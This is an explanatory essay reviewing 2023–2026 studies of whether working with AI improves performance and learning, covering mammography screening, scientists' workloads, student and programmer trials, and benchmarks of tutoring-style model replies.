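Outside the laboratory, few organisations compare a person and an AI system working together with each working alone. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, for example, had no group screened by AI alone. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, which is standard practice. In the other, an AI system (an image reader, not a language model) determined whether a scan needed one radiologist or two, and helped them find suspicious areas.

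Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Between screenings, doctors found 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the group screened with AI and 1.76 in the group screened without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists also had less reading to do, with a reduction of 44% in the interim results, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

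The trial shows that radiologists with AI can do better than radiologists without it, and that a sensible division of the work can also save time. These are excellent results for a hospital deciding whether to change its routine, but they don't establish complementarity, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone.

Speeding up one part of a job may just move the delay elsewhere. For example, a laboratory that can test four hypotheses a month will still test four if AI helps it think of twenty instead of ten. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found signs of this in a survey of 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41%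 had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses.

Among scientists who saved time by using AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the time saved checking what it had produced, and 46% spent more than a quarter. These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and the scientists were recruited through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI. The amount of checking probably varies by field, since a computer can check a mathematical proof, whereas a biologist may have to make a protein to test a prediction about it.

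### Why lists of human strengths go out of date

Advice on dividing work between people and AI often starts with a list of what each does well. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Collaborative Thought Partner*, Wilson and Burleigh assign computation, large-scale pattern recognition and synthesis to AI, and contextual understanding, ethical reasoning, creativity and value-based judgement to people. Zhu and colleagues divide the work similarly.

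Even an accurate list of what people and models each do better would be of limited use when they disagree. People might be better than models at understanding context in general, but a teacher who disagrees with a model about a particular pupil still needs to know which of them is right.

Some entries also go out of date faster than others. The best bots have nearly caught up with professional forecasters, and AI has come up with new constructions in mathematics, so "creativity" no longer belongs only on the human side. But the strongest models still judge research proposals poorly. These examples support Lin's criticism of frameworks that treat the abilities of people and AI as fixed.

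People change as well. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with more practised fact-checkers, the web evidence no longer helped. Showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered overall accuracy, though it had made no significant difference in the earlier experiment.

Scientists already depart to some extent from the usual lists of which tasks suit people and which suit models. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. When developing a specific research question, the scientists typically supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. When exploring more broadly, they often asked it what to investigate. The study comes from OpenAI and covers only people who had signed up for its plan for researchers, so other scientists may divide the work differently.

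Responsibility is an exception because it isn't a skill, so a model can't overtake us in it by scoring higher on a test. A teacher is responsible for the marks she gives even if a model marks more accurately. For the skills on the list, she would learn more from recording each time she overrules the model and, later, whether she was right. She could then see whether at least half of her overrides were justified. She would need to start a new record when the model changes.

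### Why a team's score doesn't measure learning

Between the first and last rounds, the fact-checkers working alone improved from 75.1% to 82.7%. The combined score, without help from the AI's evidence, rose only from 89.3% to 90.3%, because the combined method used people's verdicts on only the 280 sentences (15% of the total) about which the AI was unsure. An improvement of 7.6 points on 15% of the sentences adds only about one point overall.

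A team's score can also hide a decline in the person's own ability. If the person in the first example always sides with the model, the pair scores 80, and would still score 80 if her own ability fell from 70 to 50 over the year. A school should be concerned about that decline because it set the questions to improve the student, while an employer who cares only about the answers might not be, at least until the model makes a serious mistake that she would once have caught.

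Complementarity doesn't guarantee learning. A student who is good at spotting when a model's answer looks wrong and asking it to try again might do better with the model than either would alone, and still not learn how to solve the problem. Another might insist on working everything out herself, and so do worse with the model than it would alone, but learn a great deal.

In the seven medical studies, the researchers recorded each doctor's diagnosis before showing the AI's. A teacher who recorded a student's answer before showing the model's would find out what the student could do that day without the model. To find out whether working with the model had taught the student anything, the teacher would have to set the student a new problem later.

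## What learners gain and lose when a model does part of the thinking

People have always used tools to save themselves mental work, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. Someone who writes an appointment in a calendar no longer has to remember it, and it hardly matters if she then forgets it. But *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, with 172 people in each, in which offloading helped people do a simple task but made them do worse on an unexpected memory test.

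The same could happen to students who use models, so researchers have to separate the work students do with a model from what they can do later without it. A few researchers also ask whether using a model changes people's habits.

### Better answers with ChatGPT

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan. In late 2025, the students had to advise the university on how to get alumni to notice and use its merchandise shop. The researchers divided 13 classes into four groups. One group could use ChatGPT, one received a short training in causal reasoning, one had both and one had neither.

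The training was a 12-question game that taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each step should work and say when it would fail. For example, a student might suggest emailing people on the anniversary of their graduation because they will feel nostalgic, and add that this won't work on anyone who hated their time as a student.

Markers scored the answers from 1 to 5. ChatGPT raised the average from 2.09 to about 2.95 and brought the answers closer to the advice of three experts. The training didn't raise scores and may have lowered them slightly, but trained students more often explained why their ideas would work and said when those ideas would fail. Their ideas also differed more from other people's. The markers tended to give lower scores to answers with these features, because the marking scheme covered only how well the advice would promote the shop.

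Students who had both the training and ChatGPT still produced the more varied ideas. Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that people keep using a skill even when a model could do the work for them. This is encouraging, but the students had learned the skill only minutes earlier, and the researchers had asked them to use it.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a large part in this trial, and four of the 12 authors were its employees or contractors. In its own account, *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), the company writes that students weren't simply handing over their assignments, since they still had to decide what to ask and what to submit. The experiment can't support much of that because it didn't trace how students arrived at their answers. The paper is more careful and acknowledges that the students may have obtained better advice without learning anything. Nobody asked them to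 advise a second shop without ChatGPT.

### Practising with a chatbot and taking the exam without it

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did take the model away. They ran the trial in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. (*CauProphet* (2026), which reanalyses the data, counts 825 pupils in 44 classes after leaving out honours classes and incomplete records.) In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a maths topic, the pupils practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

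The classes differed only in how pupils practised. Some pupils worked from their textbooks and notes. Others also had a chatbot based on GPT-4, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had a guarded tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints without giving away the answer. Its instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes pupils usually make.

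The scores below are out of 100. For the two AI groups, each score is the average for pupils without AI plus the estimated effect of the AI.

| Group | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot improved practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor improved practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. The trial's 2025 journal version has a more precise title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

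The plain chatbot might have done harm by teaching pupils mistakes. When the researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. But if its mistakes had misled pupils, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that resembled the ones it got wrong. On practice problems where the chatbot's reasoning always failed, its help was worth about 45 points less than on problems where it never failed. On the matching exam problems the difference was only 3 points, which could be due to chance. (Mistakes in arithmetic may have done slightly more lasting harm.)

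Bastani and colleagues therefore think that pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch" instead of working through the problems themselves. If they are right, a more accurate model wouldn't remove the harm. Today's models would get nearly all of these problems right, which might make copying more tempting.

Unlike the plain chatbot, the guarded tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them from pupils, and we can't tell from the trial how much each of these differences helped. Pupils who used the tutor did no better than those with a textbook and notes, at least in an exam taken straight after practice. Both groups of chatbot and tutor users misjudged the effect on their learning. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought it had improved their exam results.

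The problem persists with newer models. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. According to Nachez, in *Helped by GPT-5, Then Left to Their Own Devices*, people who had trained with GPT-5 succeeded 57% of the time once it was gone, compared with 73% for those who had trained without it. They were also nearly twice as likely to give up. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) similarly reports that, in recent large studies, students with AI tended to do better on homework and unsupervised tests but worse in closed-book exams. Microsoft, which sells AI, warns in its review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking if students use them without extra support.

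### Learning a new programming tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

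The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points (Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The programmers without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks, and fixing them was probably good practice.

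Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of nearly everyone in the AI group and found six ways of working:

| What the programmers did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
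| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find or fix their mistakes | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The programmers who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix their code scored lowest and took the longest, so they learned less without saving time. The highest scorers let AI write the code, which suggests that people can still learn from a task they hand over if they study the answer afterwards. But there were only two people in that group, and they may simply have been good programmers.

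The researchers asked everyone to work as fast as they could, but also told them to expect a quiz. Someone with a week to learn Trio might use the same assistant differently. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, notes that the quiz came shortly after the tasks and that the six patterns don't establish what caused the different scores. Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Who Is Doing the Thinking?*, mention a controlled study that found no such harm. Beginners completed more programming tasks with an AI code generator and did no worse afterwards without it.

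### When students learn more with AI

Ordinary chatbots can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Some could use any AI tool they liked, and others couldn't use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI, and a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

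Students without AI scored 56.3% on the first test, and those allowed to use it scored 7.2 points higher. This gain of 0.28 standard deviations would move an average student ahead of about 61% of the group. A week later, the students who had used AI were still 3.9 points ahead, and markers rated their unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations higher, but neither difference quite reached statistical significance. Nobody broke the rules a week later, but more students in the AI group did so during the first test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could explain about a fifth of the first gain.

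These students did better than the Turkish pupils probably because they used AI differently. Of those who used it, 61% worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations. Another 27% asked for explanations and also had it do some of the writing. Only 9% had it do the work for them. Their essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but the essays they wrote without AI a week later were no better than anyone else's. This group probably included only six or seven students, though, and they had chosen to work this way.

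The students also had nothing to gain by finishing early, because they had to stay in the room. They spent a little less time writing and more time reading and looking things up. A student at home can use AI to finish in ten minutes and go out. Contractor and Reyes report that in a separate study of Chinese secondary pupils, the harm to exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI but took as long as the others scored just as well in the exam.

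AI tutors have raised learning in other trials too. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that students in a college physics course learned more with an AI tutor than through active learning in class. In a 2025 trial of Google's LearnLM on a school mathematics platform, human tutors checked the model's messages, and the comparison groups got ready-made hints or help from a human tutor. In both trials, the AI replaced another form of teaching, and students still had to do the physics or maths themselves.

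A model can sometimes help people learn without conversing with them. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics. Those who saw help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. The learners still had to use the model's explanations of how to do the problems.

The largest of these trials, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), involved 42 instructors and 7,200 students. The instructors designed the AI activities and chose how to measure learning before they knew which of their classes would use AI. This made it harder to pick a measure that favoured AI afterwards, but it also means the result combines many different measures. In the AI classes, instructors removed the scores of students who didn't agree to share them,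 which could distort the comparison if those students were unusually strong or weak.

Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 earlier experiments in which people learned with AI and were then tested without it. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations, with a likely range of 0.08 to 0.29. Many of these experiments used specially designed tutors, so the average is weaker evidence of what a student gains from using an ordinary chatbot alone.

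Other reviews are harder to interpret because their averages can combine scores from essays that students wrote with a model and exams they took without one. In the Turkish trial, one of those kinds of score would have shown a benefit and the other a harm. Zhang (2026), in *Intellectual Stewardship*, cites a meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues as evidence that better performance with AI may not become lasting learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found that the benefits of AI didn't vary significantly with the length of the course, the type of task or the version of the model. This doesn't show that the benefits last, since even a long course can end with a test that students take with AI.

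### Brain recordings and lasting habits

The widely heard claim that ChatGPT weakens the brain comes mostly from a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Chow (2025) reports that the researchers recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people aged 18 to 39 as they wrote several short essays with ChatGPT, with Google's search engine or with no tools. *Three Pathways of Student-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a fourth session in which people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it. Their brains showed less engagement than those of people who had written without tools all along.

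The evidence that this is "cognitive debt", as Kosmyna and colleagues call it, is weak. The comparison group had already practised writing these essays without tools, while the ChatGPT users were doing so for the first time. Less brain activity also doesn't necessarily mean less learning. A practised driver probably concentrates less than a beginner and drives better. To show lasting harm, the researchers would need to find that ChatGPT users still wrote worse weeks after they went back to working without it.

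The trials by Liu and colleagues are better evidence of a change in behaviour, because a teacher would notice and worry about students giving up sooner. But the researchers measured this soon after people lost the AI, and people may give up out of annoyance at losing it, then persist as usual the next day.

Studies of older tools make a lasting effect plausible. *The Comprehension Gap* cites research by Dahmani and Bohbot that linked habitual use of satellite navigation to worse spatial memory. Experience may protect people. Contractor and Reyes mention a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers can probably tell why a suggested phrase is better than their own, while junior lawyers may notice only that it is different. If so, students are the least able to learn by reviewing a model's work.

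### What students hand over

Shakiba and Chaffey studied which parts of the work students do themselves by collecting 962 prompts from 105 first-year students on a software engineering course in Sydney, who recorded their use of AI in weekly journals. They sorted the prompts into six levels by how much the student had contributed before the model answered. At the lowest level, a student pastes in the assignment and asks for a solution. At higher levels, the student sets conditions for the answer, or describes a fault and suggests a cause. At the highest level, the student lays out several possible designs and asks the model to help explore them.

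In 84.2% of the prompts, students did more than hand over the problem, but this figure counts even simple factual questions such as "What is a primary key?" The students also knew that their teachers would read the journals, although the journals couldn't lower their marks.

The same student often worked in very different ways. About two-thirds of the variation in level was between prompts by the same student, and a third was between students. Students explored designs early in the project and looked for faults later. It may therefore be a mistake to divide a class into students who think and students who let AI think for them. Students rarely told the model what conditions its answer had to meet, which Shakiba and Chaffey attribute to beginners not knowing enough to do so.

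In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), two of the students interviewed said that time pressure made them think less for themselves or rely more on AI. A third student admitted skipping the intermediate steps of an argument. Others said they thought about a problem first and asked for help only when they got stuck. Students in Sydney seemed to hand over more to AI in deadline weeks, but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for some students writing many more prompts than others.

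*What the submission does not show* (2026) followed students doing mathematics with language models and found that they divided the work differently with almost every prompt. A student might pose a question for the model to solve, solve a problem and have the model explain it, or ask the model whether her own idea was any good. Students left writing the solution to the model more consistently than any other part, and at most edited the text afterwards. Two students could therefore submit nearly identical text from a model even if one had only pasted in the question and the other had found the main idea and checked the argument. Only the second would have learned much mathematics, and a teacher couldn't tell from the submissions which student that was.

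### Assistants that hold back the answer

If students learn more when they have to think, developers could build assistants that make them think. Woodruff and Hewitt propose one such design, the Knowledge-Building Partner, and several companies now offer study modes. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 ordinary models support people's agency in six ways, including encouraging learning.

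In the learning tests, an imaginary student asks for help with a problem but doesn't want the answer. For example, a statistics student is using several variables to predict an outcome. She notices that adding variables lowers her adjusted R-squared, a measure of how well the predictions fit that penalises unnecessary variables. She asks the model to guide her to the reason without explaining it directly.

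Each reply starts with ten points. It loses seven for giving the full answer, five for a method that leaves the student nothing to think about, four for asking no guiding questions, and fewer for faults like a confusing explanation. Claude 3 Haiku explained the penalty in adjusted R-squared straight away and ended with zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got all ten points, asked the student what adjusted R-squared measures and suggested adding random variables to a small dataset to see what happened.

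Sturgeon and colleagues found that language models showed low to moderate support for people's agency across all six kinds of behaviour, with large differences between developers. More capable models weren't consistently better. The models they tested are now more than a year old, so newer ones may score differently.

The learning test is also easier than real life because the imaginary student has asked for guidance, and a model can score well just by doing what she wants. The history student asked for a draft. If a model answered her with questions about medieval wages, it would encourage her to learn but ignore her request, and she could open a different chatbot. The benchmark doesn't cover this case. It also can't show that a reply with ten points teaches anybody anything, because no real student reads it.

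In *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI*, Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied students using one such tool. ChatWise is a browser extension that monitors a student's conversation with ChatGPT and adds advice about how the student is learning. For example, it might suggest that students say what they already understand before asking for more. In a workshop, 18 students used ChatWise for programming and academic writing, then designed improvements to it.

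The paradox in the title is that a tool meant to protect students' control over their learning takes some of it away, because the tool determines when they should stop and reflect. The students wanted both help with the task and encouragement to think, but the two competed for their attention. They also wanted timely advice without losing the chance to notice problems themselves. An earlier study of ChatWise found that students often lost interest in its advice once ChatGPT had given them a complete solution. This suggests that such a tool should give advice before students have the answer, while they still have something to work out.

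Fan and colleagues didn't test whether ChatWise improves learning. Their paradox seems less serious for a beginner than for an expert. Teachers constantly decide when pupils should stop and think, and a pupil who learns to do this herself gains some control by temporarily giving it up. A tool that never let her take over would be more concerning.

### Which parts of the work to keep

The most useful experiments on this question gave everyone the same AI tool but steered some of them to use it in a particular way. Contractor and Reyes found six, including the comparison between the guarded tutor and the plain chatbot in Turkey. The table shows how much better or worse the steered groups did afterwards than the others, in standard deviations.

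| What the researchers added | Difference in later scores |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the AI to withhold answers | +0.18 |
| Written guidance for learners | +0.22 |
| A fixed sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
| A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| A tutor that guided learners in steps | No clear difference |
| Written guidance, in another trial | No gain in exam scores |

In the last of these trials, the guidance led students to paste in fewer questions, but they did no better in the exam. So students have to replace copying with something more useful, not just stop copying.

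The evidence is strongest for having learners attempt a solution themselves. Pupils who could get answers from a chatbot did worse than those who could get only hints from the same model. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, people who asked for hints later scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than people who asked for answers. Finding and fixing one's own mistakes probably matters too, since the programmers who left this to the model did worst. Programmers and Middlebury students who asked why an answer was right also had better scores. These last comparisons are weaker evidence, because curious people may both ask more questions and learn more, whatever tool they use.

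The evidence that students should do all of the writing themselves is weaker. The Middlebury students who asked for explanations and also had AI do some of the writing did at least as well on the first test as those who only asked for explanations. A student who wants to understand carbon capture may therefore lose little by letting a model tidy her sentences. For a student who is supposed to be learning to write, the sentences are the part to do herself. The same division of work can be sensible in one course and harmful in another. The history student's essay was probably meant to teach her both history and writing.

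None of these trials can show what will happen to a pupil who uses a model for most of her homework from the age of 11. The Turkish pupils took their exam in the same session, the programmers took their quiz within minutes, and the Middlebury students came back after a week. Small losses might fade when pupils revise for an important exam, or grow because later topics depend on earlier ones. Hannah can get through this week's homework without understanding why 1/2 + 1/3 isn't 2/5, but she will need to understand it when she starts algebra.

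The tools are changing too. Most of the students and programmers in these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o in a chat window, where they at least had to describe what they wanted. Some programmers spent several minutes writing a single question, rereading the task as they did so. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents, which can take over a whole task without such questions.
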